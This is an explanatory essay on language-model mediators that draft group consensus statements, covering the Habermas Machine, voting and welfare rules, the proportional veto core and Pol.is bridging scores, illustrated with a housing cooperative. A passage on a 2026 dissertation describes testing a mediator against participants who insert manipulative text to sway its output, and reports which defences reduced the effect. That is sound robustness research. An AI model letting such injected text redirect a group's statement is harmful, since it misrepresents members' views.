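*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early mediator of this kind, which DeepMind built from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the UK, placed them in groups, mostly of four or five, and gave each group political questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Each participant wrote an opinion, the model turned the group's opinions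 into candidate statements, and participants rated each statement from 1 to 7 on its quality and on how much they agreed with it.

The training repeated three steps.

1. The model wrote candidate statements and people rated them.
2. The researchers trained the model further on statements with an average quality rating of 6 or more. They ignored agreement at this step, so that the model would keep producing a range of positions.
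3. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two statements a person would prefer, given the question and that person's own opinion.

To answer a new question, the finished system wrote 16 candidate statements. The reward model scored how much each member would like each one, and the system returned the statement with the best combined score.

More than 70 percent of the time, groups preferred these statements to ones from models that had only received instructions or examples. Participants preferred their favorite statement to their favorite opinion from another member 65 percent of the time, but members had not written those opinions as compromises.

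About half the rounds began with the group divided on the question. In 41 percent of those, the system produced at least one statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. It failed to do so in the rest, even though the members' answers had no practical consequences. A group whose members could veto a real levy would probably reach unanimous agreement less often.

### Whose approval counts

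The system needed a rule for combining the members' scores. Economists call such a rule a social welfare function. Bakker and colleagues used a family of them. If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the members' scores, then

W = [(*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how heavily the rule penalizes inequality. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average. As α grows, the lowest score counts for more, and in the limit only the least satisfied member's score counts. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the rule uses the *n*th root of the product of the scores instead.

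Suppose the cooperative's mediator has three drafts, one supporting each proposal, and can predict the members' ratings perfectly. The ratings here are invented.

| Draft supports | A | B | C | D | E | Average (α = 0) | Root of product (α = 1) | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: full levy | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 5.0 | 4.00 | 1 |
| Q: levy with hardship exemption | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5.2 | 5.04 | 3 |
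| R: feasibility study | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.00 | 5 |

Q has the highest average score and, by a narrow margin, the highest product of scores. R has the highest minimum score. P would win a majority vote but does not rank first on any of these three measures.

In the experiment, however, the choice of function did not reliably change the average rating or the lowest one. Bakker and colleagues point out that choosing by the average had already raised the lowest ratings, which left less for the other functions to improve.

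The reward model may be another reason. It was trained on each person's comparisons of statements, which gave evidence of how much E prefers one draft to another but not of how E's scores compare with A's. Adding 2 to all of E's scores would fit those comparisons equally well. In the table, Q would then still have the best average, but its lowest score would equal R's. A rule that protects the least satisfied member therefore depends on information that the training didn't provide.

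This gap is more serious under unanimity. A reward model of this kind can predict that E prefers R to Q, but not whether E would accept either over an unrepaired roof. The mediator could estimate this better by adding "leave the roof as it is" to the candidates and checking which drafts each member ranks above it.

### Members left out of the draft

Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the statements reflected the particular people in the group or were just agreeable in general. For some statements, they silently withheld one or two of a group's five opinions from the model. On the seven-point scale, people whose opinions were withheld rated their agreement 0.47 points lower than those whose opinions were included.

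The effect is modest, perhaps because another member had often written something similar to what the missing member wrote. But it shows that the model was using what individual members wrote. Quality ratings did not differ reliably between the two sets of people, so a group could not have relied on the text's apparent quality to notice the omission.

Bakker and colleagues warn that somebody could present a mediator's statement as unanimous when it isn't, or use it to justify an action the group never agreed to. They also worry that people may mistake polished writing for agreement, which would give confident writers more influence.

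### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), is the successor to this system. It keeps the pair of models, adds a round of criticism and replaces the welfare function with a simulated election. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on each question.

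1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average length was 65 words.
2. A version of Chinchilla, trained on earlier statements that people had rated highly, writes 16 drafts.
3. A smaller reward model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the 16 drafts.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings. It compares the drafts two at a time, and a draft that beats every other by a majority wins. If there is no such draft, because the majorities form a cycle, the method compares the strength of chains of majorities. Near-identical drafts can't split the vote.
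5. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to give the members several drafts. They rank these themselves, and the Schulze method picks a winner from the real rankings.
6. Each member privately criticizes the winner. The machine writes new drafts using the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner, and the members rank the new drafts.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

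The switch from scores to rankings can change which draft a group sees. In the table, A, B and C all rank the draft for P first, so it beats each of the others by three to two. Averaging the scores would have selected the draft for Q. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* criticizes this weakness in protecting minorities.

Rankings avoid weighing how strongly one person feels against how strongly another does. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues point out that a designer could also amplify minority voices by changing the rule that combines the rankings. The same paper reports that the simulated election contributed more to the members' high endorsement than any other part of the system, so changing its rule could matter a good deal.

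### Did people prefer the machine's statements?

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one person at random from each to act as mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time.

That is a narrow win over amateurs, and it is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with a professional mediator. Its statements were about 20 words longer than the amateurs', though members still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Another 155 people, who had not joined the discussions, found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's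 view or summarized the opinions fairly.

Participants preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. To check that participants weren't just favoring the text they had worked on longer, Tessler and colleagues gave another 50 groups a mixture of revised statements that used their critiques and statements that ignored them. The groups ranked the ones that used the critiques higher.

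Members' own views also moved closer together. In one of the three main sets of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 percent before the discussion to 38.6 percent afterward, and the other two sets changed similarly. "Unanimous" here means that all the members took the same side of the question (for example, that taxes were too high), not that they all accepted the group's statement.

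A further 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any mediation, and their groups did not move closer to agreement. So seeing what others thought was not enough to produce the change found in the mediated groups. Even in the mediated groups, people said their view had not changed on 60 percent of rounds and had moved closer to the group's on 30 percent.

### The minority in the text and in the group

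Tessler and colleagues measured how much weight the statements gave to the minority. They used software that converts text into numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Then they estimated where each statement lay between the majority's opinions and the minority's. On a scale from 0 (the majority's position) to 1 (the minority's), the first statements were at about 0.29. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, so the first statements gave them weight in proportion to their numbers.

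After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. Tessler and colleagues think the first statement appeals to the majority, so the minority objects and the revision moves toward their view.

A proposal's position on this line is a poor predictor of whether it would pass. Under majority rule, three members who can outvote the other two don't need to move from 0, while under unanimity a member may use their veto even at 0.36. Q is a compromise between P and doing nothing, but E would still reject it.

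Although the text moved toward the minority, people's opinions moved more often toward the majority. Among rounds that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent and the minority in 20 to 26 percent, depending on the set of groups. The pull toward the majority is stronger than it looks from these figures. If everyone were equally likely to switch sides, minorities would grow more often than majorities, because the majority has more people who could switch.

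Members may have moved toward the majority because they found its reasons more persuasive or because they wanted to fit in. Writing and rating in private should have weakened social pressure, but members could still infer from a group statement where most people stood. The researchers tested whether groups that saw more majority-leaning statements moved further toward the majority, and found no significant link. This counts against the simplest explanation, that people drift toward whatever they read most often, but it doesn't show whether members were persuaded or conformed.

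### Ratings without a decision

Participants in all these experiments rated and ranked statements but made no binding decisions. This was also true of the "virtual citizens' assembly" that Tessler and colleagues ran with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Its groups discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Agreement that the country should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, while views on Brexit did not change.

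Someone who gives a statement 5 out of 7 in such a study loses nothing if it wins, whereas E loses 12 if the full levy passes. Because the statement would change nothing, participants also had no reason to hold out for concessions and little reason to exaggerate their objections. The experiments are therefore good evidence about which texts people like, but much weaker evidence about which proposals they would accept.

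They also concern old technology, since Chinchilla dates from 2022 and current models write far better. In 2024, the specially trained Chinchilla still did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had received only instructions. Training on people's preferences had given Chinchilla a skill that Gemini's general ability didn't provide, but a present-day model might not need that training.

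The machine also can't check facts. If all five members of the cooperative believe a wrong estimate of the roof's cost, the machine may repeat it in a statement they all endorse.

### A mediator that counts opinions

A mediator can instead be instructed to follow the majority. The doctoral dissertation *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes a system that prompts the model to label each opinion as for, against or unclear, count the labels, and write one statement "respecting the decision of the majority". This was meant to protect the mediator from participants who try to manipulate it through what they write. A model that has to show its count should be harder to sway with a single forceful message.

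Under the dissertation's definition, a position wins if more than half the members hold it. Exactly half is enough if the opposing side has fewer, and an even split between for and against counts as unclear. The printed prompt contradicts this definition. If two members are for, one is against and one is unsure, the winning position should be "for", but the prompt calls for a statement against. A group that relied on such a mediator would need to check its counting rule as carefully as the statements it writes.

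Gudiño-Rosero trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments. There were 239 yes-or-no questions for training and 62 for testing. For each training prompt the model wrote six answers, and a program scored each answer in three ways:

- one point for using the required format, with the reasoning first and the statement after it;
- up to about one point for resembling a statement written from the same opinions without any manipulation;
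- one point if the statement took the majority's side.

Training then made the higher-scoring answers more likely. Nobody rated the statements, so a member's approval had no influence on what the model learned.

The dissertation also measured how often untrained mediators follow the majority. Software classified 56 percent of the Habermas Machine's statements as not matching the group's majority opinion, compared with 63 percent for the ordinary Llama model. These figures include statements that took no clear side, which may be what a mediator looking for common ground should write. The software was trained on individual opinions, so it may misclassify group statements, which tend to be more qualified.

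For the main test, Gudiño-Rosero replaced one opinion in each prompt with an attempt at manipulation and recorded how often the statement's position changed.

| Protection | Statements that changed position |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detect and delete manipulative text | 47.7% |
| Also reduce each opinion to a position and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| Also train the model to count and follow the majority | 20.2% |

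When an untrained model with a calculator replaced the trained one, the figure was 29.6 percent, so better arithmetic explains much of the final improvement but probably not all of it. One drawback of the full system was that, when nobody was trying to manipulate it, its statement took a different position from the ordinary model's about 15 percent of the time.

These results show that training made the mediator steadier under attack. They give only indirect evidence of how well it serves an honest group, because no group saw or voted on its statements.

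In one of the prompt's examples, three participants want more money for education and two oppose it. The model answer follows the majority. It begins "We believe education funding should be increased" and then adds a call for accountability measures. This turns the two opponents' objections into conditions on a policy they oppose, and someone who read only the statement would not know that anyone had opposed it.

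For the cooperative, this kind of mediator might write, "We believe the cooperative should charge the full levy and control the costs carefully." Under majority rule, the statement would correctly predict the vote, but its "we" would wrongly include D and E. Under unanimity, it would be no use because either of them could reject it.

Counting opinions is also different from counting votes on a proposal. If the question were "Should members pay a levy for the roof?", D might answer yes but mean Q. The mediator would then count four in favor, though only three support P. Gudiño-Rosero suggests testing other rules, such as supermajority thresholds, but that would not solve this problem unless members were asked about the actual proposal.

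### The case against training for consensus

Some critics think consensus is the wrong goal, however well a system achieves it. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, raises doubts about the kind of agreement a system like the Habermas Machine produces and about whose moral views it includes. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, part of Volpe's argument is that Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher the machine is named after, did not want deliberation organized so that it ends in consensus. On this reading, Habermas sees consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discussion, and aiming for it directly may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together.

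Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the machine's design narrows what counts as political, simplifies deliberation and gives people a secondary role. The machine's training data, target and way of combining preferences all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. A commentary in *Communications of the ACM* accepts that the 2024 findings are statistically sound but also criticizes the view of deliberation behind them as too simple.

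The objection has force because a mediator can raise a statement's ratings either by finding terms that resolve a conflict or by leaving the conflict out. All five members of the cooperative might give high marks to "We want a safe roof and a fair way to pay for it," which avoids everything they disagree about. A mediator can't tell from ratings alone which it has done, so a system trained on them may learn to do both.

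Tessler and colleagues anticipated some of this, replying that a group statement can describe a range of opinions instead of expressing a single view. Members may endorse it because they think it reflects a fair process, even if they don't fully share its position. They call this a form of "settled disagreement". On this account, E could endorse a statement saying that three members want the levy and two do not, and the group could use it as a starting point for the next proposal.

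Settled disagreement could lead a group to endorse a statement, but the experiments don't show how often it did. Participants answered the question "do you personally agree with this statement?", which concerns the content and not the process. On two thirds of rounds, they also said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. This suggests that many of them endorsed the statement because they agreed with it. That counts against the idea that the statements were empty, but it also means that settled disagreement may explain only a small part of the endorsement.

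The strength of the critics' case depends on the group's decision rule. If the cooperative decides by majority, it can vote without a shared statement, and a mediator that pushes for one may hide a disagreement the members would do better to argue about. If it decides by unanimity, nothing changes until all five accept the same text, so looking for that text is part of the task, as it is when people negotiate a contract or a treaty. A text that gets five signatures by leaving out who pays would still be wrong.

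*A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, a letter by Spang and Coeckelbergh responding to the 2024 study, raises a different problem. The machine gives each member's ranking equal weight, so E's ranking counts the same whether the levy would be a nuisance or would make E lose the flat. E can explain these stakes in a critique, and the revised draft may mention them, but the simulated election has no way to give them extra weight.

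Zaghouani proposes changing the mediator's target so that it still predicts endorsement, but also adds points for covering each group of opinions and for representing minority ones, and subtracts points for leaving out important criticisms. Participants' representatives and the people running the process would agree beforehand on limits to how much each of these factors counts. Each draft would also have to name any unresolved conflict of values.

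Nobody has tested this proposal. It would penalize the statement about a safe roof and a fair way to pay, because that statement leaves out E's objection. But it measures representation by how closely a draft's wording resembles what members wrote. A draft that described E's hardship in detail and then recommended the full levy could score well, even though E would still have to pay.

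## Choosing among candidate statements under each rule

A mediator that has written 16 drafts must choose one to show the group. The Habermas Machine chooses the same way whatever rule the group uses to decide. But if a mediator can predict how likely each member is to accept each draft, it can choose the draft most likely to pass under the group's own rule.

### The chance that a draft passes

Let *p*₁ to *p*ₙ be the members' chances of accepting a draft. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them accept is the product *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ. Under majority rule, the mediator needs the chance that at least *k* accept, where *k* is the number of votes required. The mediator finds this by adding up the chances of every combination of votes with *k* or more acceptances.

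Suppose five members are considering two drafts. Three of them each have a 0.95 chance of accepting draft X, and the other two each have a 0.2 chance. Each of the five has a 0.75 chance of accepting draft Y.

| Votes needed | Chance that X passes | Chance that Y passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.906 | 0.896 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.314 | 0.633 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.034 | 0.237 |

Most of X's 0.906 chance of passing under majority rule comes from the 0.857 chance that its three likely supporters all accept it. Another 0.049 comes from cases where one of them rejects it but at least one of the doubtful members accepts. Under unanimity, X also needs both doubtful members to accept, and the chance that both do is only 0.04.

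X is therefore the better draft under majority rule and Y under unanimity. Choosing Y under majority rule lowers the chance of passing by only one percentage point, but choosing X under unanimity makes agreement about seven times less likely, so a mediator that isn't sure which rule applies should offer Y. The average chance of acceptance is a poor way to choose under majority rule, because Y has the higher average (0.75 to 0.65) even though X is slightly more likely to pass.

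Independence is a strong assumption. If all five members have the same doubt about Y, such as whether the contractor's estimate is right, they may all accept it or all reject it. Y then has a 0.75 chance of passing under every rule, which is higher than the table's figure for unanimity and lower than its figure for majority rule. The chance that everyone accepts a statement is at most the lowest individual chance, and equals it when the members' doubts overlap as much as possible. So under unanimity, the mediator should maximize the product of the individual chances if members are independent, and the lowest individual chance if they share their doubts.

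Prediction errors also matter more under unanimity. If the mediator thinks each member's chance of accepting Y is 0.80 when it is 0.75, it will overestimate the chance of majority acceptance by 5 percent and the chance of unanimous acceptance by 38 percent.

Researchers have modeled acceptance this way but have seldom matched the mediator's search to the decision rule. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, a member always accepts a text that is closer to their ideal than the status quo is, and sometimes accepts a more distant one. The required share of members can be a majority, a supermajority or everyone, but the mediator searches for a compromise the same way in each case, and the simulations used only a simple majority. *Consensus group decision making under model uncertainty* (2023) also models acceptance as falling with distance, and argues that a weighted average of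 the members' positions is the most likely point of agreement. That is a target for unanimity, but under majority rule a mediator would often do better to write for the three members who are closest together.

### Totals, minimums and rankings

A mediator may not be able to choose which draft to offer by its chance of passing alone. In the cooperative, members vote for any option they prefer to an unrepaired roof (S). Under majority rule, the full levy (P), the levy with a hardship exemption (Q) and the feasibility study (R) would all pass. The mediator needs a second measure to choose among them, and several are available.

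- The total adds up the members' gains and losses.
- The minimum looks only at the member who does worst.
- The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the members' gains over the status quo. It applies only to options that leave everyone better off.
- The Borda count gives an option one point from each member for every option that member ranks below it.
- The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, picks the option that beats all the others head to head, if there is one.

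| Measure | P | Q | R | S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 14 | 21 | 9 | 0 | Q |
| Minimum | −12 | −2 | 1 | 0 | R |
| Nash product | – | – | 16 | – | R |
| Borda points | 9 | 10 | 8 | 3 | Q |
| Head-to-head wins (Schulze) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | P |

The same five people, with the same preferences, end up with three different proposals.

The Schulze method picks P, which wins every majority vote, so it suits a mediator trying to anticipate a majority vote in which members can propose anything. The minimum and the Nash product pick R, the only proposal that gives every member a gain, so they fit unanimity. The total and the Borda count pick Q, which E would veto under unanimity and which would lose to P in a majority vote.

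The measures also need different information. The total and the minimum require numbers that mean the same thing for A as for E. The Nash product doesn't, because doubling all of E's numbers doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged, but it does require a known zero point for each member. Borda and Schulze need only rankings.

Setting the zero point wrongly can badly distort the result. If a mediator multiplied P's raw numbers, it would get 10 × 10 × 10 × (−4) × (−12) = 48,000, because the two minus signs cancel, and conclude that the levy D and E oppose is by far the best option. Adding 13 to every number would make them all positive, but then Q would have the largest product instead of R.

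Borda also has a weakness, because an option that no member puts first can decide the winner. Here, Q beats P by one point only because S is on the list. Without S, P and Q tie at six points each.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) provides some evidence about which of these measures people find fair. American adults picked the "best compromise" among three health plans affecting three equal groups. In one case, a plan cut the cost of a medical visit by $101 for two groups and $1 for the third, while another cut it by $51 for everyone. The first plan has the higher total, and the second has the higher Nash product. When the two measures favored different plans, participants chose the one with the highest Nash product 54 percent of the time if they saw only numbers and 67 to 76 percent if they also saw charts. They chose the plan with the highest total no more than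 18 percent of the time. They also preferred the Nash product to the minimum.

These participants judged the plans from outside, and every plan left every group at least slightly better off. Nobody in the study was in E's position under Q, where a compromise most people like leaves one person worse off than no deal would.

Changing the measure may also have less effect than the table suggests. Bakker and colleagues' model won every member's agreement in 41 percent of divided rounds when drafts were selected by predicted average approval, and in 32 percent without that step. But choosing the draft whose lowest predicted score was highest did not raise the minimum ratings, and if anything lowered them.

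Another approach is to use the measure while generating the statement. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, search for a statement that serves the least satisfied member. To estimate each member's satisfaction, they prompt a language model with that member's opinion and check how likely it would be to produce the statement's wording. The lowest likelihood sets the statement's score. However, this measures how much a statement sounds like E, and E could still vote against a statement that sounds like them.

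### The proportional veto core

A standard between majority rule and unanimity could give a group more power to block an option the larger the group is. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) introduces the idea with 100 people and three options. From best to worst, sixty people rank the options a, b, c, and forty rank them b, c, a, so the majority's first choice is everyone else's last. If the options are presidents, there is a good case for a, since 60 percent of the public would constantly oppose b. If they are meeting times, b is better, because a would leave the hall half empty.

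In 1981, the economist Hervé Moulin proposed the proportional veto core, the set of options that no coalition can block. A coalition can block an option if there is a large enough set of other options that all its members prefer to it. The set's share of all the options must be more than 100 percent minus the coalition's share of the whole group. Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one option.

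In the example, the forty people all prefer b and c to a. To block a, they must prefer more than 60 percent of the list to it, and b and c make up two thirds, so they can block it. A minority of thirty would need more than 70 percent, so they could not block a.

For the cooperative, the table shows the coalitions that come closest to blocking each option.

| Option | Coalition | Share of the list they all prefer | Share they need to exceed | Blocked? |
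|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | D and E | 75% | 60% | yes |
| Q | A, B and C | 25% | 40% | no |
| Q | E alone | 50% | 80% | no |
| R | A, B and C | 50% | 40% | yes |
| S | A, B and C | 75% | 40% | yes |

Q is the only candidate statement left. D and E together can block the full levy, which they could not do under majority rule. E alone cannot block the levy with an exemption, though E could under unanimity.

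*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) compares a coalition's blocking power under fixed vote thresholds with its blocking power in the core. When a proposal needs a fixed share of votes, a coalition can block either nothing or everything, depending on its size. In a group of five, blocking everything takes three members under majority rule and one under unanimity. In the core, the number of options a coalition can block grows with its size. With four options and five members, one member can block nothing, two can block one option, three can block two and four can block three.

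Unlike either voting rule, the core also gives no special protection to S, the unrepaired roof, which a coalition can block like any other option. The core is therefore a standard for choosing a draft and does not predict the vote. Q would pass if the cooperative required four votes in five, but E would still veto it under unanimity.

Because the core uses only rankings, it can include an option that nobody approves of. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues give an example in which almost everyone approves of almost every option, yet the only option in the core has no approvals. They tried a version in which people can help block an option only if they disapprove of it, but it was too permissive. In nine surveys of voters in real elections, it typically allowed an option that just 4 percent approved of.

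Their preferred version compares a coalition's size with the number of people who approve of the option, so opponents have more power when fewer people approve. Every option that survives has the approval of at least half the group. If the cooperative's members approve of any proposal that beats S, this version rejects P and keeps Q and R. R survives because nobody disapproves of it.

The core can also contain too many options to identify a single choice. Ianovski and Kondratev show that with many voters, few options and random preferences, the core contains half the options on average. A mediator would then need another measure, such as the Borda count, to choose among them.

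### Finding such a statement among endless drafts

The cooperative has four options, but a language model can write any number of statements, too many for anyone to rank. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, by Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, adapts the core to this setting by replacing the list of options with a distribution, a source that produces some statements more often than others. The size of a set of statements is then the probability that the source produces a statement from it, instead of the set's share of the list.

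It also allows some slack, so that a coalition has to exceed its usual requirement by an amount ε before it can block a statement. A statement's critical ε is the smallest ε at which no coalition can block it. Lower is better, and zero means the statement is in the core. In the cooperative, with equal weight on the four options, the critical ε is 0 for Q, 0.10 for R, 0.15 for P and 0.35 for S.

The method for finding a good statement is short.

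1. Draw a large number of statements from the source.
2. Pick a member at random and ask which remaining statement they like least.
3. Delete that statement.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one statement is left.

To see why this works, suppose some coalition prefers every statement in a set to the winner. Each time one of its members took a turn, the winner was still on the list, so that member must have deleted a statement they liked less than the winner. All the coalition's deletions therefore fell outside the set, which leaves the set too small to block the winner. The rest of the proof shows that a large enough sample represents the whole group and the whole source.

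The number of statements and questions needed grows roughly as 1/ε², regardless of group size, and no method can do substantially better in the worst case. For ε = 0.1 and 95 percent reliability, the formula gives about 10,800 statements and almost as many questions. Thirty statements are enough to include a suitable one 95 percent of the time, so most of the effort goes into identifying it.

Five neighbors will not answer 10,800 questions about a roof, but a mediator could predict their answers. The method is also risky on a very short list. With the cooperative's four options and three random turns, it ends at Q 59 percent of the time, P 22 percent and R 19 percent. P wins whenever each of the three turns goes to A, B or C.

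Small groups can avoid this lottery with veto-by-consumption, a method from Ianovski and Kondratev. Every option starts with one unit, and all members eat their least favorite remaining option at the same speed. In the cooperative, A, B and C start on S while D and E start on P. S disappears first, then P, then R. That leaves only Q, an eighth of which E has already eaten.

### How voting rules and language models compare

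Chooi and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated people. For each of six political topics, a language model played 100 voters with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each and ranked all the statements on each voter's behalf. Each method was then given only 20 voters and 20 statements, and the researchers measured its choice against the full 100.

On abortion, the average critical ε was 0.0008 for veto-by-consumption, 0.0075 for Borda and 0.0108 for Schulze. Picking a statement at random gave 0.0609. Plurality, which picks the statement with the most first choices, gave 0.0865, which is worse than random. The voting methods ranked in the same order on all six topics.

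Veto-by-consumption had an advantage because it is designed to meet the standard that the test measured. Schulze's score is more than ten times as high, but it still means that blocking coalitions exceeded their requirement by only about one percentage point on average. The cooperative is a harder case for Schulze because it has two fixed camps and few options, and Schulze's choice there has a critical ε of 0.15. The experiment supports the criticism that Schulze offers minorities no guarantee, but it does not show that Schulze usually produces bad outcomes for them.

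The researchers also had a GPT model write its own common-ground statements from varying amounts of information. The table gives the average critical ε on abortion for the general mix of voters and for an all-conservative population.

| Source of the statement | General mix | Conservatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Veto-by-consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
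| Model given 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| Model given 20 statements and the voters' rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| Model given descriptions of 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random choice | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

With the general mix, the model's statements did well on abortion. Chooi and colleagues conclude that a language model's idea of common ground fits the core closely, but the results on the other topics support this less clearly. Even the model's best version beat Schulze on only two of the six topics.

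With conservative voters, three of the four versions did worse on abortion than a random statement from the voters. Chooi and colleagues had expected trouble here because developers train these models to suit the general public. The model seems to have written for the political center of the country instead of the center of the group. Describing the voters to the model helped most, but the result was still about 80 times worse than veto-by-consumption, which chose only among statements written from the voters' points of view.

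The members of a housing cooperative are rarely a cross-section of the public. If a mediator writes a compromise itself, it should ask the members to rank that draft alongside drafts based on what each member said, and use their rankings to choose.

### Which statements are on the list

A coalition's power in the core depends on how much of the list it prefers, so whoever makes the list also has power. Chooi and colleagues see this partly as a strength. Suppose a language model produces a neutral summary 99 times in 100 and an insult to a minority once. If a slight majority prefers the insult, Schulze picks it, because many near-identical summaries count no more than one. In the core, any coalition of more than 1 percent of the members can block the insult if it prefers the neutral summaries, since they make up 99 percent of what the model produces.

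The same feature can work against a minority. Chooi and colleagues drew the statements in their experiments from the voters' own perspectives. If the cooperative did this, A, B and C would each write a version of P, the full levy, while D would write Q and E would write R. A, B and C could then block Q, because they would prefer three fifths of the list to it and need more than two fifths. D and E could not block the least bad version of P, because they would prefer only two fifths of the list to it and need more than three fifths. The core would contain only the full levy. A mediator that wrote two extra versions of P would have the same effect, even by accident.

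*Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) describes a family of cores that differ in how much weight each option carries. The cooperative's core contains only P if the weights are based on first choices, and only Q if they are equal or based on how many members place an option in their top two. The choice of weights therefore sets the balance between majority power and minority protection. With first-choice weights, an option can tie for the win even though everyone prefers another one. Rossi fixes this by giving every option a small extra weight.

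Chooi and colleagues say the distribution must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a language model without the usual final training, since such models seem more politically moderate. The conservative voters in their experiment give reason to doubt that one neutral source would suit every group. For a small group, a simpler safeguard is to list each distinct proposal once, show everyone the list before the ranking starts, and let any member add to it.

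### Bridging between groups

When thousands of people take part, a platform can look for agreement between groups instead of between individuals, which is called bridging. The voting platform Pol.is groups people by their answers and scores each statement by how well every group receives it.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula. For each group, the platform adds 1 to the number of people who agree and 2 to the number who voted, then divides the first sum by the second to get an agreement rate. The additions keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme rate. The platform then multiplies the groups' rates together.

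Suppose a housing association has one opinion group of 70 people and another of 30.

| Statement | Agree in the group of 70 | Agree in the group of 30 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 66 | 6 | 72 | 67/72 × 7/32 = 0.20 |
| K | 49 | 21 | 70 | 50/72 × 22/32 = 0.48 |

J has more supporters, so it would do better in a vote. K has the higher score because 70 percent of each group supports it.

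The formula works like the Nash product, or the chance of unanimous acceptance, but with groups in place of people. A single hostile group of any size can keep a statement from scoring well, so the standard is close to unanimity between groups. The standard within each group is far from unanimity, since 30 percent of the people in both groups reject K. A high score is therefore good evidence that a proposal will survive a majority vote without either group feeling overruled, but weak evidence that every member would accept it.

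*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) used another bridging measure, ranking statements by the agreement rate of the group that agreed with them least. It also proposed a formula with two numbers that the designer can adjust to move from that measure to overall agreement. A mediator could set those numbers to suit the group's decision rule.

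The evidence in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) gives a mediator little reason to think that a vaguer draft would win over E. The study measured vagueness by how far simulated readers disagreed about what a statement would permit in particular cases. In four Pol.is conversations, vaguer statements did not reliably win more support across groups. Among statements from the Habermas Machine experiments, the vaguer ones had fewer people who strongly agreed and more who slightly agreed or were neutral, while the number who disagreed barely changed. The simulated readers matched human ones only moderately well, and the data can't show how rewording a given statement would have changed people's responses to it.

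The most serious problem with bridging is that a statement can score well even when a minority inside a group rejects it. Suppose ten of the 70 people in the larger group cannot afford a levy. They vote like their neighbors about parking, noise and the garden, so the software puts them all in the same group. A statement in favor of the levy gets 60 of the 70 votes in that group and 27 of the 30 in the other. Its score is 61/72 × 28/32 = 0.74, far above K's, even though all ten people who cannot afford the levy rejected it. If the software had treated those ten as a separate group, the score would have been 0.07.

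This can happen whenever a minority differs from its neighbors on the question at hand but not on most of the others. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary a great deal with how the software forms the groups. Organizers can also define groups in advance, which protects the minorities they thought of. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) did this with demographic groups of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They added a second list of statements, chosen with the method that the social network X uses to select notes on misleading posts. That method estimates each statement's slant from the pattern of ratings and needs no fixed groups.

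Either approach could miss ten people who have nothing in common except that they can't pay. A mediator could look for them by comparing the reasons of everyone who rejected the levy, regardless of group.

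## Reporting disagreement when the group is divided

Once a mediator has found the ten people in the housing association who cannot pay the levy, it has to decide what to tell everyone else about them. A statement chosen for broad support will probably leave them out, and high ratings can't show whether the statement settled a disagreement or avoided one. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) makes the same criticism of the Habermas Machine. Instead of issuing a broadly supported statement, the mediator can publish the disagreement.

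### A map, a slate or a minority report

A map of positions shows how many people hold each view and which views go together. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) points out that Pol.is participants write the statements used to make its map. This limits the software's influence over the wording. In the cooperative, the map could be a single sentence: "Three members favor the full levy, one favors a levy with an exemption, and one wants only a study." D and E can see that the mediator counted them. A decision-maker can see how large the opposition is, but not the reasons for it.

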